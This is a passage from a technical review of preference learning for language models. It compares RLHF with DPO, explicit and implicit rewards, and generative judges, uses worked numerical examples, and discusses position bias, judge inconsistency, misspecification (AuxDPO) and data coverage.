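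Under that assumption, reward training in effect searches a small set of simple rewards. Reinforcement learning then computes the best policy for the chosen reward, so RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including the many that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that restricting direct training to the smaller set of policies would give the same policy as RLHF, if the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the simple reward and the restricted policy's implicit reward is itself simple. But they know of no convenient way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it.

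Part of the evidence is that grading summaries seems simple. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They also predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage on tasks where grading is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways.

For summaries of only two words, which require almost no planning, online DPO added at most about 1 point to the win rate. In another experiment, ROUGE-L replaced the judge. This metric counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's. A reward model can compute it only if it knows the human summary, and a policy that knew the summary could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the ROUGE-L score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still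 had room to improve. No such check was reported for the two-word task, where there may have been little room for any method to improve the win rate.

These results support the hypothesis but do not prove it. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but the gap has held steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset is probably far too small to determine the best policy completely. That is plausible, but it leaves this prediction untested.

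### From a simple reward to a complicated policy

The closed-form solution seems to make rewards and policies interchangeable, so it is not obvious why one should be harder to learn. The reason lies in how a policy spreads a reward over tokens. Take responses of two tokens, with beta at 1. The first token is A or B, each with reference probability 0.5, and the second is good or bad. The reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. After A, the reference model continues with the good token 90% of the time, and after B only 10% of the time. The best policy then has these log-ratios to the reference model:

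| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| B, good | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| A, bad | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| B, bad | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The sums are correct implicit rewards, exactly 1 apart. But to produce them, the policy must raise the probability of A from 50% to 68%, even though the reward does not depend on the first token. The size of the shift depends on what the reference model tends to write next. With tens of thousands of possible first tokens, the policy would have to learn a separate shift for each, while an explicit reward model would only have to recognize a good second token.

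In general, the policy has to learn the value of every unfinished response. This value is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's possible continuations. Converting a policy into an implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but computing a policy from a reward requires all these values. DPO has to learn the result of that calculation from preference pairs.

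Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem about sample size. They also use responses of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and describe them with vectors of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(a,b)$. The true reward is

$$r(a,b) = \beta\, w \cdot \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi_1(a,b),$$

where only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w$ differ from zero and $\psi_1$ is the first feature of the pair. An explicit reward model has to find those few weights. The policy's choice of first token must also reflect the value of what follows, and in the construction this makes its weights dense, so the policy can no longer exploit the simplicity of the reward.

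Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward gaps on $n$ training pairs. Leaving out constants, the error of the explicit reward model is at most $k \log d / n$. For the policy, no estimator can get the error below about $d/n$ once $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 50$ matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the explicit reward model would need roughly a third as many pairs as the policy. A share of 5% is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite measurements of 4.2% to 7.5% for one reward model with frozen features.

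The setting is very narrow, though. The proof assumes the weights for the second token are known and does not extend directly to three or more tokens. The explicit reward model adds up a score for every token, whereas a normal scalar head gives a single score at the end of the text. Most importantly, the bound of $k \log d / n$ requires an estimator that allows only $k$ nonzero weights. Fitting one generally means searching through subsets of features, which developers don't do when they train reward models.

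Shi and colleagues also analyse a method that is practical to compute, but its bound is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With a million pairs, which is $d^2$ in the example, that bound is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for $d/n$. The theorem therefore guarantees no advantage for the practical method in the range where the limit on the policy applies. If the policy is linear in features of the whole response, there is no difference in sample size.

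The claim that policies have a harder function to learn than reward models does not depend on these details, and a small experiment is consistent with it. Shi and colleagues used ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and found that an explicit reward model based on GPT-2 Large learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit reward did.

Even with unlimited data, whether a separate reward model helps depends on what it and the policy can each represent. When no setting of the policy's parameters can express the true reward as an implicit reward, but an explicit reward model can represent it, Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO under the penalized objective, and sometimes better. When the policy can express the true reward but the reward model cannot, the ranking reverses. They saw the same pattern with GPT-2 Large. RLHF beat online DPO when RLHF used the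 true reward and half of the policy's layers were frozen, but lost when the whole policy was trainable and only the reward model's last block and scalar head were. The case for a separate reward model is therefore weak when developers have to make that model much less capable than the policy.

### Grading without being able to answer

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object to the idea that a policy must learn to answer in order to grade. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model verifies with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can do this even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly satisfies

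$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The proof constructs the best policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct responses and zero for the rest, so the implicit reward gap between any correct and any incorrect response is exactly $\delta$. The partition function is greater than one, so the probability of each correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

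Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly once in a trillion attempts, the margin is 1, and beta is 0.1. The new policy is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to answer correctly, so it succeeds at most once in 45 million attempts. It still scores every correct response above every incorrect one, which makes it 100% accurate as a grader even though it is useless for solving the problem.

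The size of the margin matters more than this example suggests. If a policy verifies with margin $\delta$, the ratio of its probability to the reference probability is at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as large for each correct response as for any incorrect one, so its odds of answering correctly are at least that many times the reference model's. If judges prefer correct answers to incorrect ones 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the factor is about 9 × 10¹⁹. Even if the reference model were correct only once in a trillion answers, a policy whose implicit reward matched those judges on all responses would almost always be correct. A policy can therefore easily grade well and answer badly when only the order of the scores counts, but much less easily when the scores must also reproduce strong preferences.

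Razin and colleagues answer that, on problems that get harder with size, the reference model's chance of success may shrink faster than any inverse power of the prompt's length. The factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is fixed, so it cannot make up for that decline, however large it is. They prove that if the reference model is not an efficient generator in this sense, a policy can verify with any chosen margin and still not be an efficient generator.

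Theorem 1 is an existence result. Its proof constructs a policy by assigning probabilities to whole responses, given which ones are correct. The theorem does not establish that a language model of reasonable size can compute the corresponding probabilities token by token, or that training on a few thousand pairs would produce them.

For evidence about training, Razin and colleagues turned to Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Computer scientists widely believe that finding one is much harder than checking one as graphs grow. Each prompt listed the edges of a random graph with 10 vertices. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs, tested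 them on 200 more, and averaged the results over three runs:

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The policies had one attempt at each of the 1,200 graphs and never produced a correct cycle. Other learning rates, values of beta and graph sizes gave similar results. Training may still have raised the chance of success somewhat, because one attempt per graph cannot detect very small probabilities. The theorem allows for such an increase. The grading may also have been fairly easy. These graphs contain on average 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random ordering of the vertices would use about six edges that don't exist, and a grader needs to notice only one of them to reject it.

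The theorem and the experiment together refute the claim that a policy must learn to generate correct answers before its implicit reward can recognize them. They do not show that an implicit reward needs no more data than an explicit reward model on ordinary preferences, where the policy still has to learn the value of unfinished responses. The experiment is limited evidence on that question because it tested only one synthetic task, where the implicit reward did slightly better.

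The reply also doesn't contradict the main result of Swamy and colleagues, because the 10 to 12 points measure how well the trained policies write summaries. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. They disagree about why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately, which they attribute to relying too much on the responses' exact wording.

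## The case for asking the model to state its verdict

An explicit reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number in a single pass through the network. An implicit reward depends on how likely the exact words of the response are. A generative reward model grades in writing, so it can check a proof line by line before it gives a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a scalar head reduces many aspects of quality to one number without any reasoning. If preferred responses in the training data tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward detail or politeness where neither matters. This is an objection to skipping the reasoning, not to the Bradley-Terry formula, since a written critique often ends in one number too. How well a stated verdict fits the formula depends on what the model is asked to state.

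### The probability of Yes

In the simplest form, a program adds a question to the prompt and response, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and uses the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models for this by ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" after solutions known to be correct and "No" after incorrect ones. The loss also had a term for writing correct solutions, which, according to Razin and colleagues, was meant to preserve the model's ability to answer. The model can also reason in writing before it answers "Yes" or "No". According to *GRAM* (2025), Mahan and colleagues found in 2024 that such reasoning made generative reward models more accurate.

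Without written reasoning, this score is close to that of a scalar head. The log-odds of Yes against No are

$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{No} \mid x, y)} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the network's internal summary of the text and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the final layer's weights for the two tokens. The difference between those weights acts as a scalar head that the model already has. Razin and colleagues find that the two kinds also learn alike. With the internal summaries held fixed, a training step changes a Yes score mainly according to how similar the summaries of two texts are, and depends little on which tokens they share.

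Each response has one log-odds value, so the differences obey the Bradley-Terry algebra. If the correctness of response A is independent of that of response B, the logistic function of their log-odds difference is the probability that A is the correct one when exactly one is correct. Suppose A is correct with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. The chance that only A is correct is 0.36, and the chance that only B is correct is 0.06, so when exactly one is correct, it is A 85.7% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and the logistic function of their difference is also 85.7%.

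The raw probability of Yes ranks responses in the same order but fits the Bradley-Terry formula badly. The gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the implied preference can never exceed 73.1%, and in the example it is only 57.4%. But a Yes probability can be compared across prompts, unlike scores from pairwise training. This works only if the labels record correctness. If developers label every chosen response Yes and every rejected one No, the score also reflects how strong the competing responses were.

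### A critique that ends in a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a prompt and one or more responses, the model first writes principles (criteria suited to that prompt), then critiques each response against them, and finally gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores.

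The researchers first trained the model on sampled critiques, after discarding those whose scores contradicted the label and all critiques for prompts that were too easy. They then used reinforcement learning. When there were several responses, a critique earned +1 if it gave the best response the strictly highest score, and −1 otherwise. This reward is the same whether the scores are 6 and 5 or 9 and 1. It doesn't tie the size of the gap to the share of people who hold the preference, so the scores have no Bradley-Terry scale unless someone fits one afterwards.

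Because the critiques vary, the model can be run many times on the same question. Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 critiques, shuffled the responses each time, and added up the scores. A sum of 32 scores can take 289 values instead of 10, so ties become rarer. A scalar head gains nothing from repetition because it returns the same number every time. The researchers also trained a "meta" reward model to judge the critiques, and counted only the better half. They compared the results with an explicit reward model built on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, with all the training data that suited it. The figures are percentages on four benchmarks:

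| | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| One critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 critiques, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The final average is higher than GPT-4o's 71.3 and the 70.5 of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger reward model. But the scalar head scores higher on both PPE benchmarks, even against 32 filtered critiques. Its lead is largest on PPE Correctness, whose tasks have checkable answers and might seem to benefit most from written reasoning. The meta reward model, which accounts for 1.8 points of the final 4.2-point advantage, is also a scalar model. The principles do help, since the single-critique average fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. But more reasoning is not always better. On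 a sample of 300 Reward Bench items, DeepSeek-R1, which produces long chains of thought, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had completed only the first training stage.

Scores from a single critique cannot form a cycle, but scores from different critiques can, for two reasons. DeepSeek-GRM scores the responses together, so A may get a different score next to B than next to C. The scores are also random. Suppose that A gets 2, 4 or 9, B gets 1, 6 or 8, and C gets 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. All three average 5. But if a program draws one score for each response and prefers the higher, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times out of nine. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* defines a preference as the probability that one random score exceeds another. Averaging removes the problem if the model scores each response separately, because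 each response then has a single average score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that even rules that could produce such cycles rarely did, compared with direct comparisons.

### A choice between two responses

In a direct comparison, the model sees both responses and picks one. The verdict can be the written choice or, as in *Reward Auditor* (2025), the log-probability of the token "A" or "B" after an explanation. Bradley-Terry requires that the probability of choosing a response not depend on whether it comes first or second. It also requires that log-odds add up along any chain of comparisons, so the log-odds of preferring X to Z must equal those of X to Y plus those of Y to Z. The network may violate both conditions, because it could give every ordered pair a probability unrelated to the others.

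Order effects are common, and their size varies greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed pairs to 21 models in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If every comparison has a winner, a difference of 19.2 points means that swapping the order changed the winner in at least 38% of pairs. The true share may be higher, because changes that favour the first position cancel out those that favour the second. The researchers had predicted a difference of less than 5 points for three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was below 5, at 3.8.

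The same model can also favour different positions in different tests. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries in both orders, its two verdicts disagreed in 329 cases, and in 273 of these it chose the second summary both times. On the same data, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 inconsistent cases and chose the second summary both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 inconsistent cases and favoured one position much less strongly.

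*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) calls reasoning models almost immune to order, but it tested multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, where the right answer is often clear. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested closer, harder judgements. It asked models to tell an original research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in only one of the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects in the study, yet when it was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. The model could find the flaw and wasn't just guessing, but the order affected whether the flaw decided its verdict.

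Cycles are harder to compare between studies because the studies count them differently. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that GPT-4o's labels were intransitive on 2% of response triples. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, instead counted the prompts on which a model's preferences contained a contradiction, and found 13% to 22% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 20% to 33% for Vicuna-7B, depending on the dataset. Eight responses form 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple can produce a cycle on many prompts. These contradictions can only be in the comparisons that the model states, because a policy's implicit reward gives every response one number and so cannot cycle. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present them as a problem for DPO's assumption of a latent reward.

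Cycles are most common when the choice is difficult. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts became less transitive as the compared models got closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo's were worse throughout. Reasoning ability does not necessarily help. A reasoning model tested in *TrustJudge* (2025) was markedly less consistent than ordinary models, perhaps because training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Rewording the instructions does not help much either, as *ELSPR* (2025) cites a trial of six prompt templates that brought only limited improvement.

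### Swapping the order and fitting scores

The usual repair is to ask in both orders and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the verdicts. Suppose that the true scores of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the model adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. With 100 verdicts in each order, the expected counts are:

| Comparison | Wins for the first-named when shown first | Wins for the first-named when shown second | Total out of 200 |
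|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88 | 27 | 115 |
| B over C | 88 | 27 | 115 |
| A over C | 92 | 38 | 130 |

A program that asked only about A then B, B then C, and C then A would find a cycle, with C beating A 62 times out of 100. The order effect alone produces this cycle, and the totals for both orders don't contain it.

To fit the scores, give each response a strength $s_i$, start with equal strengths, and repeat the update that *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used to rank research proposals:

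$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} / (s_i + s_j)}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of wins for response $i$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. Each round ends by rescaling the strengths to sum to one. A, B and C have 245, 200 and 155 wins. The first round gives strengths of 0.408, 0.333 and 0.258, and later rounds converge to 0.439, 0.323 and 0.238. The fitted probabilities are 57.6% for A over B and for B over C, and 64.9% for A over C, which almost exactly match the observed totals.

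The ranking is right, but the logarithms of the strengths are only 0.31 apart instead of 0.5. Pooling verdicts from both orders pulls the win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders avoids this. For A against B, the log-odds are log(88/12) = 1.99 and log(27/73) = −0.99, which average to 0.50.

In this example, the order effect can change the winner only when the gap is below 1.5. This fits the observation in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that order matters most when the responses are close in quality. Real order effects may not be constant, though, and a cycle can remain after averaging over both orders. The fit then returns the nearest set of scores and discards the cyclic part of the verdicts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that the method usually treats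 comparisons as independent. A model that makes the same mistake 100 times on one pair violates that assumption, so the fit can assign very high certainty to a wrong score. *Who can we trust?* (2026) therefore combines several models and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are.

Ranking eight responses this way takes 56 comparisons even with one verdict per order, while an explicit reward model needs eight scores. Some developers instead train the judge to be consistent. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) writes two helpfulness scores and a ranking, and was trained on every pair in both orders. It received 4 points for a correct ranking, lost 0.5 if its scores contradicted its ranking, and received −8 for a verdict that a program could not read.

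### How much the writing helps

The clearest advantage of generative reward models is on reasoning. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most scalar models reached only about 70% on mathematics, and generative models did better. On other reward benchmarks, scalar models still held most of the top places. Generative models can also produce invalid verdicts, which a scalar head cannot. RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter generative model, gave invalid output in 46.7% of cases when it had to score responses and in 23.3% when it had to pick the best. *GRAM* instead found that the scalar model did better on data like its training data and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data.

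Explaining a verdict before giving it does not always improve the verdict. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asked models for verdicts without explanations, instability on its harder questions rose by 52% for Qwen3-30B, but DeepSeek-V3 was as consistent as before or slightly more so. The paper also found widespread contradictions between the scores that models gave to single responses and their direct choices between responses. GPT-5-Chat was among the more consistent models but still did poorly on the hard questions.

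The stated verdict may also omit information present in the model's activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used LLMBar, a set of response pairs that includes adversarial cases designed to mislead judges. On these, the stated verdicts of 50 models agreed with human judgments only 45.6% of the time on average, worse than guessing. A small classifier trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%. This is evidence for the scalar approach, since a scalar head is also a small function of the activations, although the classifier learned from labelled examples and the models stated their verdicts without that training.

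Training on verdicts alone doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that models rewarded only for correct verdicts did not reliably learn what makes code correct. Models rewarded only for their reasoning gave verdicts that did not follow from it, so the two rewards have to be combined.

A judge that does better on a benchmark may not provide better rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against 4-billion-parameter judges and rated the policies on an Elo scale. The policy peaked at 961 with a trained judge that answered directly, and at 803 with a trained judge that reasoned first. By step 460, the second policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 that a policy with an untrained reasoning judge had at the same step. In a separate comparison of reasoning judges, the most accurate one did not produce the best policy.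 *RRC* (2026) treats the conversion of judgments to numbers as a possible source of the problem, and builds the reward from the judge's ranking of several responses instead of its written scores.

### Stated verdicts and the implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can grade a response by its implicit reward or by stating a verdict when asked about the response's quality. Nothing in the DPO loss makes the two grades agree. The loss changes the probabilities of responses, and affects the verdict tokens only because the same network produces both.

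Research on ordinary language models had already found a gap between what they generate and what they endorse. *RankAlign* (2025) measures it as the correlation, over a range of answers, between the log-odds of generating an answer and the log-odds of saying Yes to it. One reason for the gap, according to *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), is that a common string of words is likely in many contexts, including when the model is asked for a wrong answer. This should affect the implicit reward less, because dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of the effect of how common a string is.

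In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the model's stated verdict and its implicit reward still disagreed about half the time. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of DPO on pairs of responses that it had written itself and labelled by scoring each response when prompted. On new pairs, the two disagreed in 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of cases in the three rounds. On pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on, they disagreed in 48% to 50% of cases.

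The two scores agreed about half the time, which would happen even if only one of them were random. On RewardBench, the stated verdicts of Mistral-7B were right only about 50% of the time, and those of its instruction-tuned version about 60%, while the implicit reward did better. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a small model judged poorly when asked to state its verdict. It is weak evidence about current models, whose stated verdicts are far more accurate.

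Zhou and colleagues then trained the two to agree. For each pair, the implicit reward gives one preference probability and the verdict token gives another, averaged over two wordings of the question and both orders. Whenever one of the probabilities was more than 70% confident, an added loss pulled the other towards it. A further term rewarded confidence, since both could otherwise agree by settling at 50%. The DPO loss used only pairs on which the two picked the same winner. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B:

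| Source of the labels | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Separate explicit reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both internal scores, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The gain is large, but the agreement loss accounts for only part of it. The full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9% in the third round. The win rate still reached 22.7% without the agreement loss, and 22.4% with the agreement loss but no DPO loss on the agreed pairs. Zhou and colleagues explain that the agreement loss already trains the implicit reward, and therefore the policy. The method also differed from the others in its judging prompts and its correction for length.

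Zhou and colleagues also found that the labels were more accurate on pairs where the two scores agreed. Independent errors would explain this. If one score is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. Training the scores to agree could reduce this benefit, because if they come to share the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. That did not happen in these experiments. For the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from round to round with the agreement loss and fell without it.

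## When preference training recovers the right implicit reward

Suppose judges choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so that a true reward underlies every preference. The true reward corresponds to exactly one implicit reward, but DPO may still fail to find it. The policy network may be unable to express it, or the pairs may leave some responses unconstrained. With few labels per pair, a mild preference can look unanimous. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has most of these problems too, although the reinforcement learning that follows can limit their effects.

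### Rewards that the network cannot express

A network with finitely many parameters can express only some implicit rewards. A reward is realizable if it matches the network's implicit reward at some parameter setting, up to a constant that can differ between prompts. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does when the true reward is not realizable.

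With unlimited labels, the average DPO loss on a pair is the randomness of the labels themselves, which no policy can change, plus a KL divergence between the true preference probability $p^*$ and the probability $p_\theta$ that the implicit reward predicts. DPO therefore minimizes

$$\sum_{y, y'} n_{y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times judges compared $y$ with $y'$. If the true reward is realizable, every term can be zero and the counts hardly matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express.

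In the paper's example, a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so all three are equally likely. A's implicit reward is therefore $\beta\theta$ above C's, and C's is $\beta\theta$ above B's. Since C is always in the middle, no value of $\theta$ gives the correct order of B, A, C.

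If judges compare only A and C, the best fit has $\beta\theta = 1$, which is the true reward gap between them. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ is 0.1. The implicit reward is then 2 higher for A than for B, although B's true reward is 1 higher than A's. The table shows how much the result depends on which pairs are compared.

| Pairs compared | $\theta$ | Order by implicit reward | Expected reward | Penalized objective |
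|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | all equal | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| A and C only | 0.100 | A, C, B | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| A and B only | −0.050 | B, C, A | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| B and C only | −0.200 | B, C, A | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| All three equally | −0.043 | B, C, A | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | B, C, A | 2.018 | 2.009 |

More labels would not help, because every DPO row already assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Comparing only B and C raises the expected reward the most, but it moves the policy so far from the reference model that the penalized objective is lower than it is for the reference model itself.

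Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF would have raised the expected reward if the reward model was accurate. But if judges compare only A and C, an explicit reward model with a separate score for each response learns nothing about B. If it scores A at 0.5 and C at −0.5 and leaves B at its initial score of 0, reinforcement learning sets $\theta$ to about 0.025, and the expected reward falls to 1.992. The explicit reward model has an advantage over DPO when judges occasionally compare the other pairs. If 98% of comparisons are between A and C and each of the other two pairs accounts for 1%, the reward model learns all three scores correctly from unlimited labels, while DPO still arrives at $\theta = 0.091$ and ranks A above B.

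A scalar head may also be unable to express the true reward, and training it then results in the same kind of compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the two networks can express exactly the same rewards, even when the true reward is not among them. If one network can express more rewards than the other but still not the true one, either method can perform better.

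The general analysis of Gopalan and colleagues assumes a beta large enough to keep the policy near the reference model, where the curved set of realizable rewards is almost flat. The three-response example doesn't need this assumption on the DPO side, because its reward gaps are exactly proportional to $\theta$. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, comparing only A and C gives $\theta = 10$. The policy then produces A more than 99.99% of the time and gets an expected reward just under 2, while RLHF with the true reward would reach almost 3. The failure still occurs at a small beta in this example, but the general results do not establish how often it occurs in language models trained with a small beta.

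Large networks can also usually fit the pairs they train on. The Pythia policies trained on Hamiltonian cycles, for example, ranked every training pair correctly. If such a network can't express the true reward, this matters mainly for the many responses outside the dataset.

### Correcting the fit with AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a free correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response. The corrections help to fit the labels, but they must satisfy

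$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0,$$

averaged over prompts. This means that adding $\delta$ to the reward would not change the policy that RLHF finds, at least to the accuracy of the large-beta approximation. The corrections can then absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot act on.

In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same correction. Setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ and making C's correction 1.5 lower than theirs reproduces all three true gaps. The resulting $\theta$ of −0.05 is close to RLHF's −0.053, however unequal the counts are. Some judges must still compare B with something, because with labels only for A against C, the correction for C can make any value of $\theta$ fit.

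The researchers trained two Llama models and a small Qwen model, each either on part of the test benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They then counted how often the trained model gave the chosen response the higher probability. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32% relative to the starting model, while DPO raised it by 14%. The same model's written answers to the MMLU-Pro exam questions were right 39.3% of the time with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before training.

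These gains may not come from the mechanism the theory describes. A language model has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the gradients in the constraint are probably linearly independent. If so, only corrections of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. But AuxDPO only penalizes violations, so nonzero corrections can account for part of each reward gap, which might help simply by preventing the policy from overfitting.

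AuxDPO also does little to help a policy grade responses. In the example, the implicit reward without the corrections still ranks C above A. Adding the corrections would fix the order, but they exist only for training responses, so they can't be used to score new ones.

### Responses that nobody compares

Even a network that can express every reward needs comparisons that determine the right one. If each response has its own score, comparing A with B and C with D doesn't determine the difference between A's score and C's. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) states that the rewards are identifiable if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. Preference datasets rarely come close to connecting all their responses, so most scores depend on how the network generalizes from one text to another.

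Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study this problem as coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. A reference model that generates the training pairs covers a policy if the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stays below some constant $C$ for every response. Global coverage means the same $C$ works for all policies.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose it produces them equally often, they have the same true reward, and beta is 0.1. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.452 has the correct implicit reward gap of zero, and both implicit rewards are −0.01, close to the correct value of zero. But the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to $y_3$, which the reference model never produces, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. If the implicit rewards were off by 0.1 instead of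 0.01, $y_3$ would get 63%. The DPO loss is the same in every case because it depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$.

The divergence is finite when the reference is a real language model, but the pairs still don't stop the policy from producing $y_3$. Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalized objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. But if the reference model gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, $C$ must be at least 10⁶⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

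Gopalan and colleagues object that global coverage is not sufficient, because DPO fails in their example even though the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. The results are compatible because Song and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference model's responses, which is not true in that example. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would ever produce the policy in the counterexample. The loss neither rules out nor favours that policy, so whether DPO produces it depends on the network and the optimizer.

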